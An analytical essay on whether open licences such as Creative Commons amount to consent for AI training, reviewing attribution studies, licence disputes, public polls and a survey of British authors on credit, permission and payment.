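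Recent measurements of attribution tend to concern software rather than images. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*) traced AI datasets into the models trained on them, and those models into applications. All the works in their main analysis had permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse as long as anyone redistributing the work keeps the licence text and copyright notice. Among models trained on datasets that came with both, about 28% kept the dataset's copyright notice. Among applications that used models that came with both, about 6% kept the model's notice.

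The 6% figure probably makes developers look more careless than they were. The researchers identified applications by finding code that loads a model by its name, and some of these applications may download the model at run time rather than redistribute it, in which case the licence might not require a notice. Names such as "microsoft/codebert-base" also identify who made the model, so a reader of the code would often know whom to credit.

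### Why people leave the name off

Many people don't know that they are breaking a licence. In Baltes and Diehl's second survey, 67% did not know that Stack Overflow's licence required attribution, and 85% of the visitors surveyed by Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues did not know which licence applied. If ignorance were the main cause, low compliance would be weak evidence against the norm, because these people weren't deliberately withholding credit. Some acted after Baltes and Diehl contacted them. One team replaced its copied snippet because of legal concerns, as did the developers of OpenJDK, a widely used version of Java. This solved the licensing problem without crediting anyone.

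People can also follow the norm without knowing about the licence. Of the 87 visitors surveyed by Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, only 13 knew which licence applied, but about 33 gave attribution at least sometimes, so at least 20 must have given it without knowing the licence. They may have felt they owed it to the author, or just wanted a link to the explanation in case the code stopped working.

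Effort explains missing credit better for pictures than for code. Someone who finds the lighthouse drawing unsigned on a message board would have to search for its maker and might not succeed. Almost half of the Pinterest pictures had no name on the page they came from. People who skip that search may believe in giving credit but think it isn't worth ten minutes of their time. A programmer copying from Stack Overflow already has the address open in a browser, but at least three-quarters of the copies had no link. Adding one takes a few seconds, so programmers who leave it out either haven't thought of it or don't much care.

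A website's design can also remove credit that someone gave. Seneviratne and colleagues noted that Tumblr could cut the photographer's name when it imported a post from another blog, so a careful blogger could seem to have left it out. Sites can add names automatically too, as Pinterest did for pictures from Flickr, Etsy and several other sources.

Jewitt and colleagues found a large difference between two platforms that host work under the same licences. On GitHub, 74% of applications had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 3% of models and 2% of datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets. Programmers on GitHub usually put a licence file in each project, whereas Hugging Face displays a licence label that the uploader enters in a form. The real gap is probably smaller, because the researchers identified GitHub licences from the files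 themselves, so projects without a licence file were unlikely to be included. Hugging Face models needed only the label.

If design is the main cause, low attribution rates are evidence about websites more than about people's beliefs. Likewise, a site that adds every name automatically would have near-perfect attribution even if its users didn't care about the norm. In *Computers Can't Give Credit*, Monroy-Hernández, Hill and colleagues (2015) studied Scratch, a site where young people share and remix animations and games. They examined how users reacted after the site began automatically listing the original creator on every remix, and interviewed 12 users. Users valued this listing less than credit from the person who had made the remix, even when both gave the same name.

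Weak commitment would count against the norm more than any other explanation for missing credits. Newspapers are a good place to look for it, because their editors usually know who took a picture and have somewhere to print the name. *Germany*, a press release from the International Federation of Journalists (IFJ), reports the results of a study of photo credits in 87 newspapers by the German journalists' union DJV. Three Bavarian papers had the highest rates, crediting between 78% and 81% of their pictures. Several large national papers credited fewer than half, and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* credited 14%. The union was campaigning for more credit, so it had a reason to publicise the worst cases. Still, ignorance and effort can hardly explain such a wide gap between professional newsrooms. The union partly blames a belief among employers that small photos don't deserve a credit.

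Sometimes the makers aren't committed to the norm either. Baltes and Diehl asked seven people who wrote the most frequently linked Stack Overflow answers whether they cared about attribution for their snippets. Of the four who replied, three said no and one said "not really", though that person would "care deeply about attribution" for an article on their own website. The four had given away small pieces of help on a site built for that purpose, and didn't expect much in return. They can't represent all programmers, but their answers show why a missing name need not mean that someone has broken a shared expectation.

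People may also expect more credit for their own work than they give others. The GitHub developers in the study by Jewitt and colleagues usually included a copyright notice for their own applications but rarely kept the notice for a model they used. Someone who never credits photographers could still be angry to find their own drawing in a training dataset. Low rates of credit are therefore good evidence that many people don't follow the norm when they reuse others' work, but much weaker evidence of what they expect when others use theirs.

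## Is an open licence consent to AI training?

People who put a Creative Commons licence on a picture agree in advance that anyone may copy it, for purposes they may never hear about. AI training can be one of those purposes, so in copyright terms the licence often amounts to consent. But this consent comes with conditions, doesn't include the consent of the people in a photograph, and makes no difference where copyright law already lets developers train without permission.

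### What the licence grants and leaves out

The plain attribution licence is the most permissive of the six. If the illustrator had put it on the lighthouse drawing, a company could print the drawing on mugs and sell them, as long as it named the illustrator and the licence. The other five add restrictions. NonCommercial rules out commercial use, NoDerivatives rules out sharing adapted versions, and ShareAlike requires adaptations to carry the same licence. The Nexa Center, an internet research centre in Turin, notes that the licences are irrevocable, so the illustrator could not withdraw that permission later.

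Licensors can only license rights that they own. Rousse (2025), in *Open Licensing, Hidden Costs*, a draft article on how Americans and their courts understand these licences, notes that the current version excludes privacy rights and publicity rights, which let people control the commercial use of their name or likeness. Licensors do agree not to enforce their own privacy and publicity rights where that would block a licensed use. Someone who licenses a selfie therefore gives up some control over the use of their face, but licensing a photo of a friend doesn't waive the friend's rights.

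The licence doesn't guarantee that the licensor owns the work, either. If the stranger who reposted the lighthouse drawing had added a Creative Commons label, a developer who relied on it would have no permission from the illustrator.

Before 2004, people using Creative Commons licences could choose whether to require attribution, and 97–98% of licences did. Creative Commons then made attribution compulsory in its main licences. The earlier figure is some of the best evidence that people can want credit without wanting to be asked for permission, because it reflects what licensors did rather than what they told a survey. But people who choose an open licence probably care less about control than other creators do, and the figure counts licences, not people, so one prolific photographer could account for thousands. Many of these licensors also wanted more than credit. Rousse cites early statistics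 in which the most popular licence also ruled out commercial use and required adaptations to carry the same terms.

### How Americans read the label

Rousse surveyed 1,222 American adults from an opt-in online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race and ethnicity. About 21% said they recognised the Creative Commons logo, but only 7% identified it correctly. Nearly as many thought it stood for closed captioning, and 24 people thought it was Chanel's logo. About 60% said they were not at all familiar with the name "Creative Commons".

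Respondents then read seven short stories about someone reusing a work. Rousse randomly assigned them to three groups, which usually saw different labels on the same work:

- an ordinary copyright notice, ending in "All Rights Reserved"
- an abbreviated licence, such as "CC BY-NC 4.0"
- the full name of the licence, after a short introduction to Creative Commons

After each story, they rated how likely the person or business was to face legal consequences, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The average ratings were:

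| What happens in the story | Did the open label allow it? | Copyright notice | Abbreviated licence | Full name and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advertising agency uses a NASA photo of Earth | Yes | 2.95 | 2.50 | 1.47 |
| A homeowner prints a picture for the living room, without credit | Arguable | 1.56 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| A print shop copies a maths workbook for a school district | Yes | 5.62 | 6.07 | 5.33 |
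| A bicycle shop uses a photo in a Facebook advertisement, without credit | No | 3.25 | 3.27 | 4.09 |
| An entrepreneur sells over 6,000 posters of a picture, without credit | No | 5.87 | 5.71 | 6.11 |
| A concert promoter uses a photo from Wikipedia, without credit | No | 3.94 | 4.48 | 4.92 |
| A student uploads music to a file-sharing site | Yes | 4.71 | 4.19 | 3.35 |

Two stories had a different label in the first column. The NASA photo was labelled "U.S. Government Work", and the Wikipedia photo appeared as a search result with no copyright notice. Rousse counts the homeowner's print as a breach, but Creative Commons says the duty to give credit applies only to public sharing, so the homeowner may have done nothing wrong.

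In the school story, the licence allowed the copying, but people who saw the abbreviated licence thought legal trouble was more likely than people who saw an ordinary copyright notice did. With the full name and introduction, the rating fell to 5.33, which was not significantly different from the rating for ordinary copyright. The 5.33 comes from a smaller replacement sample because the original group had seen the wrong version of the story.

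The print shop story was a hard case, however, because the licence ruled out commercial use and the shop was a business, so readers could reasonably have suspected a breach. The story was based on a real lawsuit, in which a judge ruled that a shop may do paid copying for a non-commercial user. The file-sharing story is a simpler test, since the music's licence required only attribution and the files named its maker. Even so, the average rating with an abbreviated licence was slightly above the midpoint. People who got the licence's full name and an introduction were better at telling permitted uses from breaches, though the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

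These ratings measure how much legal trouble people expected. Rousse asked separately what the consequences should be if the owner sued, on a scale where 1 meant none, 4 meant something like a court order to stop or a moderate fine, and 7 meant something like a large fine or prison. For the school copying, the averages were 5.04 with a copyright notice, 5.50 with an abbreviated licence and 4.52 with the full name and introduction. For the file-sharing, they were 4.15, 4.09 and 2.88, in the same order.

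With abbreviated licences, respondents wanted slightly harsher consequences for the permitted school copying than for the entrepreneur who sold thousands of uncredited posters (5.25). They wanted almost none for the homeowner (1.53), who hadn't given credit either. They seem to have given more weight to the scale of the copying and who profited from it than to the licence. None of the stories involved AI, but training by a large company also involves copying on a huge scale for profit, so it would be unsafe to assume that the public thinks a Creative Commons label settles whether training is allowed. The survey asked the general public, so it can't show what licensors themselves meant to allow.

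### Three disputes over permitted uses

In 2007, Virgin Mobile ran an advertisement in Australia with a photograph of an American schoolgirl. Her church counsellor had taken the picture and posted it on Flickr under an attribution-only licence, which allows commercial use. Her parents sued on her behalf for invasion of privacy. A federal court in Texas dismissed the case in 2009 because it had no jurisdiction over the Australian company, so it did not rule on whether the advertisement violated her rights. The counsellor could license the photograph but not the girl's likeness, and crediting the counsellor would not have resolved her objection to the use of her image.

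Flickr users objected in 2014 when the site began selling prints of their Creative Commons photos and keeping all the revenue. *Free-riding and copyleft in cultural commons like Flickr*, a post on the blog lu.is, describes two main reactions. Some people thought the sales were horrible and blamed Creative Commons, while others couldn't see why anyone was angry about a use the licence plainly allowed. Flickr told photographers to switch to a non-commercial licence if they didn't want commercial use.

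The post argues that the ShareAlike term gave photographers little protection. People often choose it so that anyone who benefits from their work has to give something back, but it applies to adaptations, and a print is a copy. Photographers could also see their picture on sale at a specific price, which made the sales feel more personal than a company's use of software written by hundreds of people. Flickr had done little to explain the licences to its users, so many may not have understood what they had agreed to. The post suggests that Flickr should perhaps have dropped the idea or shared the money, whatever the licence allowed. The main complaint was about payment, so putting the photographer's name on every print would not have resolved it.

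The third dispute is the closest to today's arguments about AI. In 2019, news broke that IBM had built Diversity in Faces, a dataset for training facial recognition, largely from Creative Commons photos on Flickr. Creative Commons responded at the time that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". It recalls this response in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026), and now describes the episode as a flashpoint between what the licences legally allow and what people intend when they share.

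Two groups had reason to object to a dataset like this. The people in the photos could object, like the girl in the Virgin advertisement, that a photographer's licence did not amount to their own consent. The photographers had given permission to copy, but some may have had blogs and textbooks in mind rather than surveillance. IBM's dataset and MegaFace, another collection of faces, were no longer available by mid-2020.

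### Did licensors agree to training?

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, argue that dataset builders wrongly treated open licences as consent. Since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, medical researchers have been expected to get informed consent from the people they study. Prabhu and Birhane say that AI researchers abandoned this standard when they began to collect millions of photos of people from the web. In their view, a Creative Commons licence covers only copyright, not privacy or "consent to use images for training", but curators treated it as a "consent-included green flag". They call this mistake the Creative Commons fallacy.

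Prabhu and Birhane's main example is Open Images, a dataset of about nine million pictures, many of them from Flickr. They found images of children in it and confirmed with an uploader that there had been no consent. Their table of large image datasets lists the number of consensual images in Open Images as zero.

Their argument is convincing for photos of people, because the licence excludes privacy and publicity rights. It is less convincing for the lighthouse drawing, which shows nobody. Only the illustrator's consent is at issue there, and a licence is a form of consent. Counting no images as consensual assumes that a licence is not consent, which is the point in dispute.

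There is a good case that the licence covers training. Its purpose is to let people use a work without asking, and nobody who offered a work under it in 2004 could have listed every future use. An illustrator who wanted more control could have added a non-commercial term or kept ordinary copyright. If every new technology required new consent, nobody could rely on the licence, including the teachers and archivists it was meant to help. Creative Commons accepts part of this argument. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) says that people often interpret a licence as permission for AI use, and that this interpretation "follows from how the licenses were designed".

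This argument depends on licensors having understood what they were agreeing to, and some clearly did not. Rousse describes a photographer who sued a map publisher for putting his picture on the cover of an atlas. He had chosen a licence that allowed commercial use, but he repeatedly objected to it, and he lost the case. Legal permission from someone like him does not show that he is happy with how his work is used.

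The argument also applies only to licensors who allowed all kinds of use. A company can't claim that people who chose a non-commercial licence agreed to commercial training. Even the most generous licensors agreed to reuse on the understanding that others would credit them. A developer who trains on their pictures without naming them may be within the law, but doesn't give them the credit they asked for in return.

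An open licence is strong evidence of legal permission but weak evidence of how the licensor feels about AI. Creative Commons says that some creators are comfortable with AI systems using their work, others are not, and many are somewhere in between.

### When the conditions apply

Creative Commons advises developers to first ask whether they need copyright permission. Training usually involves copying works, but many countries have exceptions that allow some of this copying. If an exception applies, the developer doesn't have to follow the licence's conditions, such as giving credit or avoiding commercial use. Creative Commons has argued that most training of generative models is probably fair use in the United States, and that the European exception for text and data mining can also cover it, though copyright owners can opt out of much of that exception.

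Courts have not settled the question. In the Creative Commons presentation *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, Hollich (2026) lists two conflicting American decisions. Courts found that training was fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic* but not in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. In Germany, a photographer lost a case against LAION, the organisation behind LAION-5B, and the ruling allows non-profit research bodies to collect works for training datasets.

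If no exception applies, the developer needs permission and the terms of the licence matter. Creative Commons distinguishes between what the terms legally require and what a cautious developer could do to follow them anyway:

| Term | When it applies | What a cautious developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | When the developer publicly shares the work or an adaptation | Link to the source of the dataset, or to the work itself if an output can be tied to it |
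| ShareAlike | When the developer publicly shares the work or an adaptation | Release any public model or output based on the work under the same licence |
| NoDerivatives | When the developer publicly shares the work or an adaptation | Leave the work out of the training data |
| NonCommercial | Whenever the developer needs permission | Avoid commercial gain at every stage, from copying the data to sharing the model |

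On this reading, if a company downloads the lighthouse drawing under a plain attribution licence and trains a model on it in private, it either doesn't need the licence or has permission under it. Either way, it doesn't have to credit the illustrator for the training copy. It would have to give credit if it needed permission and published the drawing in a dataset, or if its model produced a near-copy for the public. If the drawing had a non-commercial licence and no exception applied, a company training a commercial model would not have permission to use it.

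So private training doesn't trigger the attribution condition that nearly all early licensors asked for. Even when a developer breaches a licence, suing can be difficult. Rousse points out that in the United States, copyright owners have to register a work before they can sue in federal court, and that Creative Commons hardly mentions this in its advice to licensors.

Creative Commons reviewed its advice in 2026 and left it largely unchanged. *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* (2026) still recommends the most flexible licence that suits the licensor's aims. A stricter licence may put off teachers and translators without stopping AI developers, who may not need permission anyway. Creative Commons' *CC License Guidance* says that not sharing a work is the only way to guarantee that it won't be used for AI. An illustrator who leaves an open licence on a drawing after reading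 this may have accepted that training is hard to prevent, without approving of it.

### CC signals in 2026

Creative Commons has been working on a separate tool, CC signals, for people who want to share their work but set terms for AI. Under the first draft, published in June 2025, people who share works or look after collections would state their preferences, and AI developers would follow them voluntarily. The draft's conditions included credit and money or other contributions, either to the creators or to the wider community that supports shared work. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), another condition would have allowed only open-source AI models to use a file. Creative Commons planned to release an early test version that November.

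Creative Commons changed its plan after people told it that preferences without enforcement would not give them any real power. In April 2026, it explained why it would not rewrite its licences to solve the problem. The licences cover only copyright and closely related rights, and new restrictions on AI could cause confusion because people rely on every copy of a licence having the same terms. Some of its licensors also see any attempt to control AI uses beyond copyright as a betrayal of open sharing, while others see it as essential.

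By November 2026, CC signals had become a standard contract between AI developers and organisations that offer bulk access to their collections, for example through a dataset download. *Advancing CC Signals* (2026) describes a two-day meeting in Chicago where possible early users, including the Wikimedia Foundation and the Munch Museum in Oslo, helped refine it. Creative Commons plans to release a public test version in early 2027. A contract could impose conditions even where copyright law allows training, because the developer would have to accept them to get access.

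Creative Commons' *Attribution and AI Outputs* (2026) explains that developers can name a model's training datasets, but that crediting individual works is harder because they usually can't tell which works contributed to a particular output. Creative Commons has therefore introduced a looser idea of credit called SourceConnection, which aims to make a model's links to its sources more visible without promising to name the maker of each work.

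The contract may help museums and libraries pay for the heavy traffic that AI developers create. It offers less to the illustrator, who would not be a party to it. If a museum held the lighthouse drawing in an open collection, the museum would negotiate the terms, so the arrangement is closer to delegated consent than to individual permission. A developer who found the same drawing on the stranger's message board would have no reason to sign, because they wouldn't need the museum's copy.

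## What does the general public expect of AI companies?

Most people never choose a licence for anything they post, so pollsters have to ask them what they expect. In most polls, more people object to AI companies freely using other people's work than accept it. The margin varies widely with the wording and the sample. A poll for the technology industry found more support than opposition when it asked about letting AI "learn" from public web pages. Many people have no firm view.

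### Ninety percent of 212 people

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports the most lopsided result, from a 2025 survey of 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners in academia and industry. Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should be able to train models on "publicly available data", such as social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". Among the public, 90% were against this and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of practitioners.

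Loakman and Lin present this as opposition to training on copyrighted material without the owner's consent, but their question did not mention copyright. Respondents could have been thinking of social media posts as different as a poem and a photo of someone's child. The question also specified a strict form of consent. Someone who rejects training without "explicit informed consent" might still accept a well-publicised opt-out, or insist on a signed agreement.

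The sample is a bigger problem. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and SurveySwap, a site where people fill in each other's surveys, and encouraged them to pass the survey on. This produced a convenience sample, made up of whoever was easy to reach and willing to answer. More than half of the respondents were born between 1981 and 1996, most lived in Europe, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. With a random sample of 212 people, the 90% figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. That margin doesn't apply to volunteers, because people who are angry about AI have more reason to answer.

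There are signs that this happened. In the public group, 77% expected AI's long-term effect on society to be negative, compared with 40% of the 5,119 Americans whom Pew Research Center (2026) asked in February 2026 about AI's effect over the next 20 years. The questions differed, and Pew let people say they weren't sure, but the gap is large. Loakman and Lin found no significant difference between the technology workers in their public group and the rest of that group, so that imbalance may not have mattered much, but this finding doesn't show that the group resembled people who never saw the survey.

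The comparison with practitioners is somewhat safer, since both groups volunteered in similar ways. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may see licensing as slow and expensive, and may benefit personally if their companies avoid it. Even so, about two-thirds of the people who build or study AI systems opposed training without consent.

An older American poll on a similar question found much less opposition. YouGov's *Do you think that AI companies should or should not be allowed* (2024) asked 12,841 adults in May 2024 about training on "the open internet", and told them that this includes "large amounts of copyrighted data". 44% said companies should not be allowed to do it, 20% said they should, and 36% took neither side. Opposition was similar in both main parties, at 43% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans. The two surveys also differ in country and year, so the sample can't explain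 the whole gap. Still, quoting the 90% figure as public opinion leaves out that a survey about 60 times as large found less than half as much opposition.

### Two British polls and their sponsors

Cambridge University Press & Assessment, a publisher of books and journals that would benefit if AI companies had to pay for content, commissioned YouGov to survey 2,221 British adults. InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results* reports that 67% supported making companies pay for what they had used from content creators, and 9% did not. The publisher found similar views in all age groups and regions.

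The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wants Britain to make it easier to train AI on copyrighted work. In February 2026 it published a poll by the research firm Freshwater Strategy. According to CCIA's *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026), voters supported, by a margin of 14 percentage points, allowing AI models to "learn from publicly available online content", such as news articles, forums and images.

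A lead of 14 points could mean 57% against 43%, or 34% against 20% with nearly half undecided, so it doesn't show that a majority was in favour. Support was also concentrated among people who use AI, who favoured the idea by 37 points. If these are the 68% of voters who reported using AI assistants, the other 32% must have opposed it by about 35 points to bring the overall lead down to 14.

Freshwater Strategy (2026), like its client, describes the finding as support for "AI-friendly copyright reform". But the question, as CCIA describes it, was about public web content and did not mention copyright. Some supporters may have assumed that the rules already allow free use of anything on a public page, in which case they were not asking for reform.

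A third British survey was designed to make people choose between competing aims. The research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights ran it in December 2025, with YouGov collecting the data, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Their report, *UK Compass*, is also not neutral, since it advises campaigners on how to win support for stronger AI rules. In the survey, 70% chose the statement that creators should have to "give explicit permission and be compensated", 17% chose the statement that AI companies need lawful access to copyrighted material to keep the UK competitive, and 14% were not sure.

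The wordings below are paraphrases, and the first two follow the sponsors' own descriptions:

| | Publisher's poll | Trade association's poll | Forced-choice survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the material | Technology companies | AI models | AI companies |
| What they do | Use it for training | "Learn from" it | Get lawful access to it |
| What the material is | Content from creators | Public websites, blogs, news articles, forums and images | Copyrighted material |
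| What respondents judged | Whether companies should pay | Whether the UK should allow it | UK competitiveness against permission and payment for creators |
| Result | 67% yes, 9% no | Supporters ahead by 14 points | 70% for creators, 17% for access |

The first two results don't necessarily conflict. A person can think AI companies should be allowed to train on the lighthouse drawing and should pay the illustrator for it. Respondents didn't have to choose between these views in either question, so the same voter could have contributed to both results.

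The wording probably pushed people in different directions too. Students "learn" from library books, and few people would expect them to pay every author. The publisher's question mentioned the creator and was about companies that had already used something belonging to someone else. The trade association's description mentioned neither creators nor companies. Leaving out companies could matter a lot, because a question about "AI models" gives people less reason to think about who profits. In the *UK Compass* survey, 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and unfavourable views of AI companies outnumbered favourable ones by 24 points.

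Earlier questions in a survey can affect later answers. CCIA's poll also asked about the benefits people get from AI, whether they would be at a disadvantage without it, and whether they worried about Britain regulating it more than other countries. If those questions came first, voters would have been thinking about the advantages of AI when they reached the question about web content. People also tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, which may also have influenced the answers. *UK Compass* cites this tendency as a reason for offering two opposing statements.

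The forced choice is flawed too, because it combines permission with payment. Someone who wanted only payment had to choose the same answer as someone who would refuse any sum. It also reveals little about people's views on opt-out rules. *UK Compass* claims that fewer than one in five people support the UK government's proposed opt-out plan, but the survey didn't offer that plan. An opt-out falls between the two statements, since companies get access unless a creator objects. Some of the 70% might have accepted it, though others would surely have found it too weak.

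To measure the effect of the wording, a pollster would have to randomly assign the two versions within one sample and compare the answers. Without that, the two sponsors' results could also differ because of who took part, or when. Opinion doesn't seem to change quickly, though. In March 2026, YouGov's *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to 'scrape' content* (2026) asked 9,816 British adults about companies taking content from publishers and artists to teach AI models "how to create similar content". YouGov had asked 5,406 adults the same question in October 2024, and the share choosing each of the five answers changed by no more than four points.

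### What the UK consultation measured

The most widely quoted British figures come from a government consultation rather than a poll. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the government invited anyone to comment on four options for copyright and AI. At the time, it preferred an opt-out rule.

It received 11,520 responses, about 1,400 of them by email. The percentages cover only the 10,112 people and organisations that used the online form, as the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) explains:

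| Option | Support among online responses |
|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Allow training unless the owner opts out | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

The emailed responses didn't always state a preference, but officials thought they generally expressed similar views.

The 3% is the share who chose the government's option among people who had heard about the consultation and cared enough to answer it. TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* presented it as the share of the public that agreed with the government. Most responses came from copyright owners and the creative industries, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). More than 3,000 were based on templates that campaigning organisations wrote and circulated.

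Self-selection on this scale can make an evenly divided public look heavily one-sided. If a million people want licences and a million want an opt-out, but one in 100 of the first group responds and one in 1,000 of the second, the government would receive 10,000 responses for licences and 1,000 for the opt-out. About 91% of the responses would favour licences. More responses wouldn't correct this, because the share would still be 91% if ten times as many people in each group replied.

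Template letters are a legitimate way to take part, and a consultation is meant to gather the views of those with most at stake. Officials read every response without using AI, and recorded the arguments as well as the preferences. The responses are good evidence that organised creators strongly opposed the plan, and that most technology companies that replied wanted one of the two exceptions. The *UK Compass* survey, despite its awkward wording, is much better evidence of the views of people with no creative or commercial stake.

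### Worry and payment in Australia

Talbot Mills Research's *Consolidated findings* (July 2026), prepared for SafeAI.org.au, reports that 72% of Australians are very or moderately concerned about copyright issues "stemming from the training that AI models require". The figure comes from a vague question in a nationwide survey of 2,010 adults in January 2026.

Respondents rated 17 possible worries, and at least 66% were concerned about each one. Copyright ranked near the bottom, well below misinformation and cybercrime (both 84%) and slightly above AI's use of energy and water (69%). People who are uneasy about AI in general may express concern about most of what a pollster lists. Concern about copyright also doesn't show what a person wants done about it. An AI enthusiast who fears that lawsuits will slow AI down could give the same answer as a novelist who is angry about infringement.

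The six online focus groups that Talbot Mills held in May 2026 are more informative about payment. Participants from the outer areas of Sydney, Melbourne and Perth considered several ways to deal with AI training. Most thought AI companies should pay licence fees in Australia. One man said it should be "the same as me buying a book". The most popular idea in all six groups was a scheme modelled on radio, in which companies would pay a capped fee and artists would share the money.

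Radio stations usually pay for the right to play a large catalogue without asking each songwriter about each song. A similar scheme for AI would pay the illustrator of the lighthouse drawing but might not let them refuse. Participants liked it as a fair compromise that would get money to creators without driving investors away. Many seem to have been thinking more about fair pay than control, though this doesn't mean they would reject a right to refuse.

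Participants were less sure that payment would work. In the June groups, one participant pointed out that a model may draw on hundreds of thousands of sources and asked whether each creator would get "like, one cent". Others wondered who could enforce the rules against foreign companies. Participants still wanted creators to be paid, and thought the money should come from the companies that profit, not from taxpayers.

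Talbot Mills's summary refers to "majority support" for a fair deal for creators. The evidence comes from the focus groups, which are good for learning how people reason but too small to show what share of Australians agree. One exercise in the May groups had only 34 participants.

### Copyrighted works and personal posts

An illustrator who objects to training may want a fee, while a parent whose child appears in a photo on the same website may not want it used at any price. Pollsters often cover both kinds of material in one question. Loakman and Lin's examples included social media posts, and CCIA's included forums and images, so neither result can show whether people think differently about a professional drawing and a family snapshot.

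Survey questions about privacy give limited evidence of what the public expects of AI companies. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% of Americans thought that greater use of AI would make their personal information less secure, 3% thought it would make it more secure, and 16% weren't sure. Among respondents who don't use AI chatbots, 54% said concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason, and another 24% said it was a minor one. Among the Australians surveyed in January 2026, 82% were concerned about data privacy breaches and surveillance, 10 points more than were concerned about copyright.

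These answers suggest that personal data worries more people than copyright does, but the concerns extend well beyond training. Someone may be thinking of hackers, facial recognition or a chatbot that remembers their medical questions. Pew's sample is more reliable than the others because Pew recruits people by randomly selecting home addresses instead of relying on volunteers. But none of the questions it published from the 2026 survey is about whether companies may train on people's posts, photos or creative work.

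People aren't always more protective of personal data than of creative work. *UK Compass* asked whether the National Health Service should share anonymised health data with trusted researchers and companies to develop treatments. The public was 48% against and 41% in favour, compared with 70% against and 17% in favour on copyright. Health records are highly personal, but the promise of anonymity and better treatment probably made sharing them more acceptable. Respondents were offered no comparable public benefit in return for artists' work. The purpose seems to matter as well as the kind of material.

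No form of agreement satisfies everyone. Participants in the June focus groups in Australia thought that consent was necessary but not sufficient for employers to monitor staff with AI. Many said that people who agree to keep their jobs aren't really free to choose. "There's consent, and then there's, you know, consent," one said. A user who accepts a website's terms has more freedom than an employee, but someone who holds this view might still not regard a clause about AI training, deep in those terms, as real permission.

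### Credit, and people who aren't sure

Few pollsters have asked about credit. The best evidence is a February 2024 Pew survey of 10,133 Americans, again from its randomly recruited panel. In Pew Research Center's *Many Americans think generative AI programs should credit the sources they rely on*, 54% said that programs such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E need to credit the sources behind their responses, 14% said they don't, and about a third weren't sure.

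Pew also described seven things that a program might produce. Support for credit was highest, at 75%, when the program's text matched a journalist's almost word for word. It was 67% both for images in the style of a current artist and for text in the style of a current author. Even when a program only summarised information about the US population, 60% wanted credit.

That last figure suggests that people want credit for more than one reason. Fans who name an illustrator are giving a person recognition, but readers may want a source for Ohio's population so that they can check the answer. Support for credit was also almost as high when AI imitated an author who had died many years ago (65%) as when it imitated a living one. Some Americans who want AI programs to give credit may therefore care more about reliable information than about what a company owes to artists.

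Pew's questions about credit all concerned what a program produces. A developer could satisfy many of the respondents who want sources credited by linking to them in its answers, without asking anyone's permission before training.

The share of people with no clear view varies as much as the share who object:

| Question | Protective answer | Opposite answer | Neither | Protective share among those who took a side |
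|---|---|---|---|---|
| May companies train on the open internet? (US, 2024) | 44% | 20% | 36% | 69% |
| Must AI programs credit their sources? (US, 2024) | 54% | 14% | About a third | 79% |
| Should companies pay for creators' content? (Britain) | 67% | 9% | 24% | 88% |
| Permission and payment, or easier access? (UK, 2025) | 70% | 17% | 14% | 80% |
| May companies train on public data without informed consent? (volunteers, mostly European, 2025) | 90% | 4% | 6% | 96% |

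Some of this is due to the format. Loakman and Lin used a five-point scale, so the 6% in their row are people who chose the middle. The forced-choice survey gave respondents an argument for each side, which makes it easier to answer without having thought about the subject before. It is hard to know whether the arguments helped people express an opinion they already had or gave them one. Details can also make a question easier to answer. In Pew's survey, the share who weren't sure fell from about a third on the general question to 19% on the one about the copied news article.

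Many people also don't know what AI companies do now. In YouGov's American poll, 28% thought the companies rarely or never had permission to use copyrighted material, while 22% thought they usually or always did. People who believe companies already ask permission may see no need for a new rule, and could change their minds if they learned otherwise. In the Australian focus groups of June 2026, at least half of each group had heard that companies train AI on creative work without permission or payment. The researchers thought these participants expressed their opinions more sharply than the May participants had.

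None of these surveys asked the same people about both credit and permission for training. The closest comparison is between the two American polls from early 2024. In one, 54% wanted AI programs to credit their sources, and in the other, 44% opposed training on the open internet. The share who held both views could therefore be anywhere from zero to 44%.

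## Do creators want credit, permission or payment?

Most creators say they want credit, permission and payment when a survey asks about each one separately. Their priorities become clearer when they explain their answers or have to choose. Some don't want credit because it would connect their name to whatever a model produces. Many would accept payment for training they can't prevent, but in one Australian survey nearly four in five authors and illustrators said they would refuse permission at any price.

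### The survey of 13,574 authors

Unlike the public polls, ALCS's *A Brave New World?* covers credit, permission and payment in a single survey. ALCS, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, collects money for British writers when others use their work. In the summer of 2024 it emailed the survey to its members and promoted it on social media. It received 13,574 responses, 97% from writers and 3% from people who represent a writer's estate. All of them had to answer these questions, which are paraphrased here:

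| Question | Yes | No | Unsure or "it depends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should AI developers ask your permission to train on your work? | 91% | 3% | 7% |
| Would you want credit? | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| Would you still want or expect payment without credit? | 96% | 4% | Not offered |
| Would you want compensation for past training? | 92% | 3% | 4% |
| Would you join a paid scheme if case-by-case licensing wasn't viable? | 81% | 5% | 14% |
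| Would you support a licence for AI training? | 48% | 17% | 35% |

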